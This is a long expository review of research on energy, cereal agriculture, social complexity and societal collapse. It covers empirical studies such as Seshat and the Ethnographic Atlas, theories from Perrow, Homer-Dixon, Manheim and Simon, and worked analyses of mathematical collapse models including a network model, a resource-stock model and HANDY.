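Mayshar and colleagues first used the Ethnographic Atlas, which describes more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. Its hierarchy score, which *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* says is still used throughout the social sciences, counts levels of authority above the local community. Simply comparing crops and hierarchy could mislead, because rulers might force farmers to grow grain. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used only the variation in cereal growing predicted by the land's natural advantage for cereals, since rulers cannot choose their soil and rainfall. They found that growing cereals increased hierarchy considerably, while more productive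 land had no detectable effect. Societies that lived on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. Where tax data existed, cereal growers were also taxed more heavily.

The Atlas mostly describes societies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and it over-represents isolated peoples with little hierarchy. Some other feature of the land might also explain both which crops a society grew and how hierarchical it was. The study therefore also uses a second dataset, which covers the territory of 159 modern countries at half-century intervals. The exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492 serves as a natural experiment. Africa and Eurasia gained a new cereal, maize, and new root crops, including cassava and potatoes. Both kinds of crop could make a country's land more productive, but only an increase in the advantage of cereals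 over root crops was followed by more hierarchy. European conquest also changed governments as the crops spread, so the test depends on how well the analysis separates the effects of conquest from those of the crops.

The archaeological tests use evidence from closer to the time of the first states. Mayshar and colleagues counted radiocarbon-dated sites from before and after farming arrived, and found that farming led to more traces of complex hierarchy only in areas where it probably began with cereals. They also mapped the wild relatives of crops to estimate which plants early farmers could have domesticated. Hierarchy was most likely where cereals were available and roots and tubers were not. One explanation is that farmers with a choice preferred roots and tubers because they were harder to take from them.

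Hawaii is a useful case for comparing this theory with the military one. The islanders' staple was taro, a root crop, and before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778 the islands had four or more rival chiefdoms. This fits the cereal theory, which allows for local chiefdoms without grain. According to Turchin and colleagues, the ruler Kamehameha I then obtained Western weapons and soon united the archipelago in one kingdom. The staple was still taro, so although easily seized grain may help a state to form, it was not necessary in this case.

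Mayshar and colleagues accept that none of their tests is conclusive and that they have not identified the mechanism. Cereals might encourage hierarchy because people need leaders to manage shared granaries, or because grain is easy to trade. They found no effect of land productivity, but that doesn't prove the effect is zero. And potential calories per hectare, like Seshat's yields, are a poor measure of how much each person has left after meeting basic needs.

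### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Turchin and colleagues included a variable for cereals among their 17 predictors, but it appeared in only one of the three best models, where its effect was negative and not significant. The two studies therefore seem to have opposite results on both farming questions.

| | Seshat regressions | Cereal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of productivity | Positive | None found |
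| Effect of cereals | None found | Positive |
| Measure of productivity | Estimated yields, which change with farming methods | What the land could produce |
| Measure of complexity | Size, levels of hierarchy, specialised government | Levels of authority, presence of states, ancient cities and monuments |
| Main comparison | One century with the next in the same region | Mostly one place with another |

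The measures of productivity differ most. If farmers in a valley adopt better ploughs and triple their harvest, Seshat's yield figure rises but the land's natural potential stays the same. Ploughs, irrigation and better seed might raise complexity even if naturally fertile soil does not, so both results on productivity could be right.

The results on cereals are also compatible, because a region's staple crop seldom changes. If growing cereals helped a region to develop chiefs and officials long ago, its current complexity score already reflects much of that advantage. The dynamic regression then estimates only what the crop adds over the next century, which may be too little to detect in 35 regions. Cereals could help to explain where hierarchy first appeared, even if weapons and better farming explain how far it grew.

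More broadly, the possible causes are hard to separate because they tend to rise together. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that productive farming, large groups, cities, hierarchy and inequality often coincide. Small differences in how researchers measure one of them can therefore change which one appears to be the cause.

### A newer test of population and complexity

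In *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) model a large society as a network of people spread over a territory. More intensive farming raises population density until formal rules have to replace personal knowledge. The model predicts that territory grows with population to the power 5/6 and complexity with population to the power 1/6. Data on hundreds of societies support both predictions.

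In this model, a society with ten times the population of another has about 6.8 times the territory, so its density is about 1.5 times as high. Its complexity is also about 1.5 times as high. Complexity grows much more slowly than population, so a society with a million times as many people would have only ten times the complexity.

This agrees with Taylor and Tainter's account of how extra food leads to institutions, which the 2022 regressions did not support. Both results can hold, because a pattern across societies of different sizes does not show whether institutions allowed populations to grow or larger populations required institutions. The energy in the model comes from intensifying agriculture, so the model supports a role for more food per hectare but does not show whether that food was cheap.

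### Energy and the structure of modern economies

Modern economies have much better records. *Relating energy use to economic complexity*, a University of Texas thesis, uses data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2011 to look for evidence for or against Tainter's theory. It measures complexity by the entropy of each country's input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how evenly these transactions are spread. The thesis then compares entropy with national energy consumption and production.

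The standard formula for entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all links between buyers and sellers, where p is the share of total spending that goes through each link. In an economy with four links, if one carries 97% of the spending and the others carry 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If each carries 25%, it is 2 bits, the highest possible value for four links. An economy therefore scores higher when its spending is spread more evenly over more links.

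Entropy has the advantage of defining complexity without reference to energy, apart from what industries spend on it. It captures differentiation fairly well but not organisation. An economy would score highest if every industry bought equally from every other, with bakeries spending as much on steel as on flour. The measure also depends on the list of industries. If the list stays the same, adding a new specialism within the health sector or a new layer of managers within a firm doesn't change the table.

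If energy use and entropy rise together, the result fits both White's theory and Tainter's. The theories differ on the order, so a researcher would need to see whether energy use rises before or after the economy becomes more complex. Seventeen years is a short period for this test, especially when recessions and changes in fuel prices affect both. National figures can also mislead, because a country that closes its steel mills and imports steel uses less energy at home while still depending on energy used abroad. The thesis also calculated its measures for the whole world, which avoids this problem.

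Total energy use also doesn't show whether the energy was cheap. A similar study could use the estimates of fossil fuels' energy gain since 1971 to test whether economies became more complex when their energy gain rose. This would test premise 1 more directly.

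## When complexity outgrows the capacity to manage it

A society may have enough energy to run its complex systems and still be unable to understand, coordinate and repair them. This unmanaged complexity, the subject of premise 3, is a separate problem from diminishing returns. For example, officials may fully understand a tax office that spends more than it collects, and a power grid can be worth many times what it takes to run even if no engineer can foresee every way it might fail.

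Management can fail because people lack information, because faults spread, or because upkeep falls behind. Banks lacked information in the financial crisis of 2008. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, they could no longer tell whether their trading partners were sound, so they stopped doing business with each other, according to *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015). A fault spread through the car industry in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut a single factory. Carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it, according to Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*.

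In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow reports that petrochemical companies gave the riskiest maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced and poorly trained workers, and that accidents rose, apparently as a result. Cheap energy might make missing information and spreading faults more common by supporting larger networks. But it should make maintenance easier, because repairs take fuel, materials and labour.

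### Size and information in the Seshat data

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Jaeweon Shin and colleagues studied how size and information develop together. They used an earlier version of the Seshat databank, with 414 observations of 285 societies in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. Turchin's team had already combined 51 variables into nine measures. Four mainly concern size: population, territory, the population of the capital and the number of levels of hierarchy. Shin and colleagues relate the other five, which are writing, texts, money, infrastructure and government, to a society's capacity to process information.

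Their method, principal component analysis, replaces overlapping measures with new, uncorrelated scores. The first score rises with all nine measures and accounts for 77% of the variation. The second accounts for only 6%, but it rises with writing, money and texts and falls with territory and population, so it indicates whether a society is further along in information or in size. Shin and colleagues ordered the observations by the first score and calculated the average second score at each stage.

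This average fell, rose and fell again. Societies at first grew mainly in size. After what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing, money and texts developed faster than size. After a later point, the Information Threshold, size again grew faster. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the Information Threshold around AD 400 and had crossed it by 500, as its rulers prepared to register commoners and control them directly. By 600 it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and fiscal system, and a formal law code. The ruling clan's territory also expanded greatly between 400 and 600.

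A likely explanation is that a chief can remember what a few villages owe, but the ruler of a thousand villages needs written lists. The graphs don't prove this, because a turn in the average shows only which side was growing faster, and size may have kept growing throughout. By 1500 the Incas had passed the Information Threshold on the first score, but their second score was extremely low because they ran a very large empire with knotted cords instead of writing. The Spanish conquered them a few decades later, so we can't tell whether poor records would eventually have broken up the empire.

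Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies collapse without an obvious outside cause because they never develop enough capacity to process information. Such a society might be poorly connected to others, fail to hold together internally, or lose to better-organised rivals, although losing to a rival is an outside cause. They discuss the Mississippian chiefdoms of the American Midwest and Southeast, which repeatedly grew and broke up. But the chiefdoms also had disputed successions, wars and poor maize harvests, and Shin and colleagues accept that these may be enough to explain the instability. Cahokia, which is in the sample, peaked just below the Scale Threshold around 1200, so it is not a clear example of a society outgrowing its records. The databank was too small to test the mechanism.

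None of the nine measures includes energy. Larger harvests could speed up growth in size, but they could also feed the clerks who keep the records. In Childe's account of the first cities, granaries supported officials and gave them a reason to develop writing and arithmetic.

### Energy use that rises and falls in step

A well-run society can still suffer when others get into trouble. *Synchronization of energy consumption by human societies throughout the Holocene* (Freeman, Baggio and colleagues, 2018) examines whether energy use in different societies rises and falls together, which ecologists call synchrony. The ancient data are radiocarbon dates from the western United States, the British Isles, Australia and northern Chile, covering the last 10,000 years. For comparison, the paper uses energy statistics since 1880 from Canada and seven European countries.

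Radiocarbon dating gives the age of material that was once alive. Freeman and colleagues used it to estimate energy use by counting dated pieces of wood, charcoal, seed and bone from ancient rubbish, reasoning that people who consume more energy leave more waste. The count also depends on what survived in the soil and where archaeologists chose to dig, so it is at best a rough guide to total energy use. It cannot measure energy per person or energy gain. Nor can it measure complexity, because a hundred new hunting camps could leave as many dates as one new town.

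Freeman and colleagues found that the long-term trends were closely related. The average rank correlation was 0.79 among the ancient records and 0.94 among the modern ones, where 1 means that two records rank the periods in the same order. But two societies that never meet will have a correlation of 1 if energy use rises steadily in both, even if it rises much faster in one. Most of the records rise, so these figures mainly show that many societies came to use more energy.

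The short-term ups and downs are better evidence that societies affected each other. Freeman and colleagues labelled each point in a record as a peak, a trough, a rise or a fall, then measured how well one record's sequence could be used to predict another's. Many pairs matched more closely than expected by chance, and pairs on the same continent matched most closely. Sunspot records, which they used to estimate the sun's energy, had almost no relationship with energy use. They concluded that trade, migration and conflict probably linked the societies.

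Shared weather could produce the same pattern, because neighbouring regions tend to have droughts at the same time and sunspots are a poor guide to local rainfall. Freeman and colleagues don't rule out climate, partly because south-east England and Colorado matched unusually well. Converting radiocarbon ages into calendar dates can also create false matches by bunching dates from unconnected places into the same decades. The matches also appeared in the unconverted ages, but atmospheric changes can bunch those too.

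If the synchrony is real, it matters because societies can't help each other when they are all in trouble at once. In the earlier Chaco Canyon example, two communities with independent harvests both go hungry in 4% of years. If their harvests always failed together, both would go hungry in 20% of years. The links that cause synchrony can also spread a crisis, because a town that loses its customers buys less from its suppliers. Freeman and colleagues treat such cascades as a possibility but did not trace one in their data.

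They also raise the possibility that protection against ordinary bad years leaves a society more exposed to unusual ones. For example, if a canal gets farmers through short droughts, more people may settle on the irrigated land. A drought longer than any the builders had known would then affect more people than it would have without the canal.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains how a complex system can fail even when nobody makes a serious mistake. It grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. The accident involved four separate failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but together the failures produced misleading readings,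 and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow calls interactions complex when parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't expect. Coupling is tight when people have little room to delay a step, change the order or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

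Adding managers doesn't solve this problem. Tightly coupled systems need fast central decisions, because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But operators are more likely to understand an unexpected combination of small faults, so they need the freedom to act. Perrow found no clear way to combine central control with that freedom, short of a major redesign that would make the system less efficient.

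Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. He classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes. He also observes that almost all systems that start out complex and tightly coupled later become simpler or looser. Jet engines, for example, are less complex than the piston engines they replaced. According to a rival school, High Reliability Theory, training, learning from experience and a strong commitment to safety can prevent accidents in dangerous systems. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. Whole societies, though, are more loosely coupled than reactors, as universities are, because people can usually delay a project or find another supplier.

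Energy affects how much damage an accident does more than how likely it is. According to a review in American Scientist of Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe*, concentrations of energy, such as dams and explosive or toxic substances, are one of his three main causes of vulnerability. But a society with energy to spare could also more easily choose safer designs that are less efficient. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

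### The ingenuity gap

In *Ingenuity Theory*, a lecture to the Royal Society, Homer-Dixon defines ingenuity as sets of instructions, much like recipes, for arranging the physical and social world to achieve our goals. Technical ingenuity produces things like laptops, while social ingenuity produces courts, markets and parliaments. A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs more of these instructions than it can create and put into practice.

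The need grows partly because engineers improve machines by adding parts. Modern cars are easier to start than older ones but harder to repair, so owners turn to specialists, who often turn to other specialists. Networks also have more connections and move information faster, so their managers face problems they didn't know to look for. On the supply side, some scientific problems are difficult to solve. Physicists in the 1950s expected commercial fusion power by the end of the century, and when Homer-Dixon gave the lecture it was still about fifty years away. Even when someone knows the solution, powerful groups that would lose from it may block it.

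Homer-Dixon describes people as using ingenuity to guide how energy is applied. More energy therefore gives them more to guide. In a 2000 talk at the Carnegie Endowment, he included rising consumption of energy and materials among the reasons why problems were outgrowing solutions. But in *The Ingenuity Gap*, he argued that scarcity can also widen the gap between the ingenuity a society needs and the ingenuity it can supply, by raising the need while reducing the supply. A country short of water, for example, needs better institutions for sharing it, but rival groups may be too busy fighting over it to agree on any.

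Homer-Dixon's work with Walker and others on the 2008 crisis gives cheap energy a more definite role. Oil was cheaper in real terms from 1986 to the early 2000s than from 1973 to 1986. Together with container shipping, this made transport inexpensive and encouraged companies to use suppliers around the world. Demand then grew, older fields declined and new oil yielded less energy relative to the energy used to produce it, so the market had little spare supply. Oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel in the first half of 2008. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues suggest that expensive petrol pushed many American homeowners with long commutes into default, which reduced the value of investments backed by their mortgages.

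This sequence fits the commitments version of the claim, in which people build on cheap energy and get into trouble when it becomes expensive. But the evidence for it is limited. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. They also describe causes with no direct link to oil, such as easy credit, weak regulation and investments too complicated for buyers to judge. And the world economy did not collapse, because central banks supplied trillions of dollars and governments took over failing companies. Society had enough capacity to manage the crisis that time, though Homer-Dixon and colleagues warn that many of the underlying stresses remained.

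The ingenuity gap is as hard to measure as the benefits on Tainter's curve, and measuring it carries the same risk of circular reasoning. A more independent test would compare how long different countries take to solve similar problems.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is much broader. It holds that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He presents it as an addition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which a single dangerous invention could devastate civilisation. Manheim argues that a build-up of useful inventions could do so too.

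If a system needs every one of its N parts, and each part fails independently with probability F in a given year, the system fails that year with probability 1 − (1 − F)^N. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system with ten parts has about a 10% chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has a 63% chance. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, whereas an older one needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals.

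For such failures to bring down a civilisation, Manheim adds three conditions:

- People cannot go back to simpler systems. A dairy farm that has given up paper records, for example, may not know what feed it has when its software stops working.
- Failures are rare enough for people to build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace.
- Failures spread from one system to another or share a common cause.

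Under the second condition, moderate investment in safety can make matters worse. It prevents the small failures that would have warned people, so they keep building and the eventual failure is larger. Companies also tend to spend too little on safety, because a company can lose only what it has, even if its failure does much more harm to everyone else.

The hypothesis also rests on assumptions, and Manheim says it would be refuted if they proved false. At least one critical system must keep sacrificing resilience for efficiency, and some of its weaknesses must be hard to find. Resources must also not become overabundant, because a society with more than enough could easily make its systems robust. In this respect, the hypothesis implies that cheap energy makes collapse less likely, unless competition uses up the new resources, as it could for the village with armed neighbours.

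### Backups, repair and modules

Manheim's calculation depends on every part being essential, but extra parts can be backups. The table shows how often a system fails when each essential part has a 1% chance of failing in a year. In the last column, a tenth of each part's failures come from a cause that also disables its backup.

| Essential parts | No backups | Independent backups | Backups that share some causes of failure |
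|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 66% |

Giving each of 100 parts an independent backup doubles the number of parts but cuts the risk of failure from 63% to 1%. If some causes can disable a part and its backup together, the risk rises to 10%, still far below 63%. More parts can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how people connect them. The carmakers' many paint suppliers gave them no protection because they all bought their pigment from the same factory.

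Homer-Dixon and colleagues point out that connections can also help with repair, because a network can bring in supplies from nearby parts to fix a local failure. Complexity also provides specialists, such as engineers and doctors, whom a society of identical farming villages would lack in an emergency. The benefit is smaller when every place is in trouble at once, which is why synchrony matters.

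The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave a more general reason to expect complex systems to survive. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers who each make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers. If the first is interrupted before he finishes a watch, it falls apart and he must start again. The second builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current unit. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and the second about 1,170. The first therefore takes about 2,000 times as long, though Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.

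Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each unit and weakly between units. He compared it to a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside each room. Heat spreads quickly through one room but takes days to even out across the building. In a society built this way, a failed harvest or a rebellion in one province would take time to affect the others, giving people a chance to respond.

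Simon's political example is the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up after his death into some of the major units that had composed it instead of crumbling completely. Modules limit how far a society falls, but they don't guarantee that it stays united. By Tainter's definition, losing the top level of government so quickly could still count as a collapse.

Real societies are also less modular than Simon's watches. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on the philosophy of social science, gives the example of a business lobby group that influences both government policy and the strategy of a healthcare system, and so does not belong neatly to either. The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Simon's view of social complexity is significantly incomplete by the standards of newer theories. Modularity can also disappear over time. In the years before 2008, the largest banks became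 more closely connected and held more similar assets, so the crisis could spread more easily.

### Whether cheap energy widens the gap

Cheap energy helps a society build things and support the people who look after them. It could still widen the gap between complexity and the capacity to manage it if construction responds faster than management. Suppose a society's managers can always handle the complexity it had ten years ago, because training specialists and setting up institutions takes that long. If complexity grows by 1% a year, it is about 10% above what they can handle. If cheap energy raises growth to 3% a year, it is about 34% above. The gap would close within ten years if growth stopped, so the danger in this example comes from the speed of growth rather than the level of complexity. But cheap energy might also shorten the delay by helping to fund more schools and better communications.

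Nobody has measured this delay across many societies, and the evidence doesn't establish that cheap energy generally increases complexity faster than the capacity to manage it. The Seshat data suggest that information systems often catch up with size and then make further growth possible. The 2008 crisis is the best example of complexity outgrowing that capacity, since cheap oil helped create global networks that few people understood, but it is only one case, and energy was only one of its causes. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for particular systems, such as reactors and banks, but much less so for whole societies.

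How people use the extra energy probably matters more than how much they have. A city could use cheap fuel to run more trains on the same tracks, or to keep spare trains and close lines for repair. Competition and the pursuit of profit favour running more trains, and the network may keep working as long as fuel stays cheap. If fuel becomes expensive, the city has more to maintain and fewer resources to do it with, and upkeep is one of the easiest things to put off.

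## Mathematical models of energy, complexity and collapse

A modeller can double the energy supply of a simulated society and see what changes, an experiment that historians cannot run on a real society such as Rome. The result depends on the modeller's assumptions, so a model can show which assumptions lead to the conclusion that cheap energy makes collapse more likely, but it cannot prove that this is true of real societies. Each model in this section has one or more quantities that represent cheap energy, and the question is what happens to the society when they increase.

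### A network of labourers and administrators

*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) turns Tainter's theory of problem solving into a few rules. The model society has 400 nodes, each standing for a long-lived unit such as a family line. Any two nodes have a 2% chance of a social tie, so a node has about eight ties on average. Every node starts as a labourer. Some later become administrators, who produce nothing themselves but make the labourers tied to them more productive. These "coordinated labourers" gain nothing further from a tie with a second administrator. The number of administrators is the measure of complexity.

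Each time step has three stages:

1. A random shock lowers the resource R from its maximum. The average loss is about 6%, but roughly one step in 28 brings a loss of more than 20%.
2. The labourers produce energy E = R(N_L^a + c·N_C^b), where N_L is the number of uncoordinated labourers and N_C the number of coordinated ones.
3. If energy per head is below a threshold, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most ties. The first administrator is simply the labourer with the most ties.

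The exponents a and b are both 0.75, so doubling the labourers in a group raises its output by only 68%. The factor c, set at 1.05, is the extra productivity of coordinated labourers. One passage in the paper gives 1.05 as the value of a, but the model requires a to be below 1, so 1.05 must be the value of c. A 2021 draft of *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* used 1.05 as the exponent for coordinated labourers, which may explain the error.

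The maximum resource is 400/400^0.75, or about 4.47. At this value, 400 labourers produce exactly 1 unit each when there are no administrators and no shock. The threshold is also 1, so at the start even the smallest shock causes a shortage.

Schunck and colleagues also give formulas for the average numbers of each kind of labourer. With 10 administrators, 390 of the 400 people are labourers, and each has a 0.98^10, or 82%, chance of having no tie with an administrator. That makes about 319 uncoordinated labourers and 71 coordinated ones. Their outputs before multiplying by R are 75.4 and 25.8, or 101.2 in total. Multiplying this total by R (4.47) and dividing by 400 gives 1.13 units per head. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of administrators, along with the chance that a shock in any one step will cause another appointment.

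| Administrators | Uncoordinated labourers | Coordinated labourers | Energy per head without a shock | Chance of another appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 391 | 8 | 1.04 | 56% |
| 10 | 319 | 71 | 1.13 | 16% |
| 22 | 242 | 136 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 50 | 127 | 223 | 1.10 | 24% |
| 100 | 40 | 260 | 0.94 | 100% |
| 200 | 4 | 196 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 0.37 | 100% |

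The return on complexity is the change in E when the society appoints one more administrator. The first administrator adds about 15 units to a total of 400. Between 10 and 22 administrators, each new one adds less than 1 unit, and between 50 and 100, each reduces E by 1.3 units. Once there are 82 administrators, energy per head is below the threshold even without a shock, so the society appoints another at every step until nobody is left to work. On these averages, it takes about 390 steps to reach 82 administrators and another 318 to reach zero output. The simulated societies last longer because they appoint the people with the most ties first.

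The simulations produce the same rise and fall, which resembles Tainter's curve. But most of the early gain comes from how the equation groups labourers, not from better management. Coordinated and uncoordinated labourers have separate diminishing returns, so two groups of 200 produce 19% more than one group of 400 even with no productivity bonus (c = 1). At the peak, energy per head is 15% above its starting level, and it would still be 13% above without the bonus. The rise and fall therefore comes largely from the form of the equation, so its resemblance to Tainter's curve is weak support for his theory.

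### Escaping the ratchet

Schunck and colleagues tried values of c between 1 and 3 and found that higher productivity lengthened survival more than anything else. The probability of a tie between each pair also had to be at least about 2%, but raising it further made little difference.

They then let people change roles at random, so that administrators sometimes went back to work and labourers sometimes became administrators. If p is the chance that a person changes role in one step, N the number of people, N_A the number of administrators and P the chance of a shortage, the number of administrators changes on average by

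p(N − 2N_A) + P

per step. When almost everyone is an administrator, about pN of them return to work in each step, while shortages add at most one. Collapse therefore stops being a stable end point once p reaches 1/N, which is 0.0025 for 400 people. Just above this value, at 0.00275, a simulated society lasted longer but produced very little energy. At 0.02, the share of administrators settled slightly above one half, and the society was still going after 5,000 steps.

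That society survived on about half the energy per head that the threshold represents, although Schunck and colleagues describe the threshold as the society's vital needs. This was possible because nobody in the model dies of hunger, and a society survives as long as some people are still producing.

In the model, an administrator never becomes a worker again unless roles change at random. Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that this rule leaves collapse "hardwired into the system". They defend it as a way to set out the logic of Tainter's theory, in which a society with limited energy, recurring problems and complexity that it can't reduce must eventually collapse. The simulations therefore illustrate this argument but do not test it. The Byzantine state did reduce its complexity, so the rule does not hold for every society.

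The model also ends in the opposite of collapse in Tainter's sense, because complexity is at its maximum when output reaches zero. A real society would presumably break up long before all its farmers had moved into administration.

### Twice the energy in the network

In this model, the maximum resource represents cheap energy, because raising it lets the same labourers produce more. Doubling it has the same effect on appointments as halving the threshold. Schunck and colleagues report that a low threshold considerably lengthened survival and frequent resource shortages shortened it.

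Doubling the resource greatly reduces the risk of a shortage. Each of the 400 labourers then produces 2 units, so only a shock that destroys more than half of the resource causes a shortage. The chance of such a shock is 0.5^15, or one in 32,768, per step. In a run of 10,000 steps, about three societies in four would never appoint an administrator.

Cheap energy keeps this society simple and safe, so premise 1 is false in the model. This result depends on Tainter's assumption that people add complexity only when they have a problem to solve, and on needs staying the same. If people came to need 2 units each instead of 1, the society would be exactly as fragile as before.

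This can represent the commitments version of the claim, in which a society takes on needs it can't shed. Suppose energy doubles, needs double with it, and energy then falls back to its old level while needs stay high. Even the best arrangement now gives 1.15 units per head against a need of 2, so the society appoints an administrator at every step and reaches zero output within 400 steps. Without the extra energy, it would have lasted about 700 steps, on the averages above.

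### Energy flowing down a chain of stocks

In the network, the resource recovers after every shock. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, instead modelled a resource that people can use up. They compare a society to a food chain in which energy passes from one stock to the next and finally becomes waste. Each flow is proportional to the sizes of the stocks it connects. In the simplest version there are only two stocks, and the rule gives these equations:

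- Change in resources = −k₁ × resources × economy
- Change in economy = k₁ × resources × economy − k₂ × economy

Here k₁ measures how easily the economy extracts the resource, and k₂ how fast the economy wears out. The economy grows while k₁ × resources exceeds k₂. Bardi and colleagues give 0.1 for k₁ (production) and 0.5 for k₂ (depreciation), but with a resource stock of 1 these values would make the economy shrink from the start, so they may have been swapped. The calculations below use 0.5 for k₁ and 0.1 for k₂.

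| Starting resource | Ease of extraction (k₁) | Peak size of the economy | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0 |

The economy starts at 0.01 in every case. Doubling the resource almost triples the economy's peak, and making extraction twice as easy raises it by about 40%. Both changes also make the economy grow faster at first, but it still ends the same way because nothing replaces the resource it uses.

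The fuller version has four stocks: resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. Bureaucracy covers everyone who doesn't produce, including the army, the nobility and priests. It draws on the economy but also helps production, for example by providing laws that protect a mine from rivals. Production is therefore k₁ × resources × economy × (1 + bureaucracy). Bureaucracy grows by k₃ × economy × bureaucracy, which is taken from the economy.

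Bardi and colleagues set k₁ to 0.38, k₃ to 0.3 and the initial resource level to 1. An extra unit of bureaucracy then adds 0.38 times the resource level to the economy's growth rate and subtracts 0.3. The net effect is positive until the resource falls to about 79% of its original level, and negative after that. Depletion causes this change, since the same bureaucracy would remain useful if the resource lasted.

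In most runs, every stock except the first rises and then falls, usually faster than it rose. In some runs the bureaucracy disappears before the economy, which Bardi and colleagues compare to the loss of central government in medieval western Europe. In others it outlasts the economy, as Constantinople survived the loss of most of its empire.

They also plotted production against bureaucracy. The curve rises, flattens and falls, then loops back below its earlier path. Halving the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't restore the output that the society had when its bureaucracy was last that size, because the resource is gone. Simplification might therefore save a state that has too many officials, but it would do much less for one that has run out of fuel.

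Bardi and colleagues regard the similarity to Tainter's curve as support for his theory. However, their two-stock model produces a similar curve without including bureaucracy, so depletion alone can produce a curve of this shape. The 2019 journal version of *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* uses the size of the economy as its measure of complexity. One of their historical examples, American whaling between 1820 and 1880, also illustrates the effect of depletion. They plot sperm oil production against the fleet's tonnage and attribute the industry's collapse to whalers catching too many whales.

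If the resource regrows in proportion to its size, the two-stock model becomes the standard equations for predators and prey, and both stocks rise and fall in endless cycles. The average size of the economy over a cycle is then the resource's growth rate divided by k₁. Faster regrowth and easier extraction could both be described as cheap energy, but doubling the growth rate doubles the average economy, while doubling k₁, which makes extraction twice as easy, halves it.

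### Population, nature and elites in HANDY

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, also started from the equations for predators and prey. Their model has four quantities, which are commoners, elites, nature and stored wealth. The two that matter most for energy are

- Change in nature = γy(λ − y) − δxy
- Change in wealth = δxy − what commoners and elites consume

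where y is the amount of nature, x the number of commoners, λ the most that nature can hold, γ its speed of regrowth, and δ the share of nature that one commoner extracts in a year. Only commoners work. Each receives a subsistence income as long as there is enough stored wealth, and each member of the elite receives κ times as much.

Both classes have a birth rate of 3% a year in most runs. Their death rate is 1% a year in good times and rises to 7% in a famine. Stored wealth delays the famine, so the population can keep growing for some time after nature starts to shrink.

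The extraction rate δ is the closest equivalent to energy gain. When nature is untouched, a worker produces δλ a year, which we can compare with what a person needs to subsist for a year. Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without elites and raised δ in stages. The table adds the gain and the population that nature could support in the long run, both calculated from their equations.

| Extraction rate compared with the best rate | Output per worker compared with subsistence, at the start | Population that nature can support | Result |
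|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 75,000 | Smooth approach to a stable level |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | 48,000 | Overshoot, then a stable level |
| 4 | 5.3 | 33,000 | Repeated booms and collapses |
| 5.5 | 7.3 | 25,000 | Full collapse |

Only the society with the highest energy gain collapses completely. Its easy surplus lets the population grow, and the larger population takes more from nature than can regrow. Even in the first row, where the population levels off smoothly, growth stops only when hunger has raised the death rate to match the birth rate. Everyone then lives on two thirds of a subsistence income.

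Other ways of adding energy do less harm. Doubling the speed of regrowth doubles the population that nature can support at any extraction rate. Doubling nature's capacity triples that population, from 75,000 to 225,000, if people keep extracting at the rate that was best before the change, although that rate is now twice the best one.

The full collapse is not necessarily permanent. Nature shrinks in proportion to what remains, so in exact mathematics it never reaches zero. Karpovich (2023), in *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, reproduced all the results but noted that, with more precise arithmetic, a minute amount of nature can sometimes survive and regrow after a long time. This makes no practical difference within the 500 to 1,000 years the runs cover.

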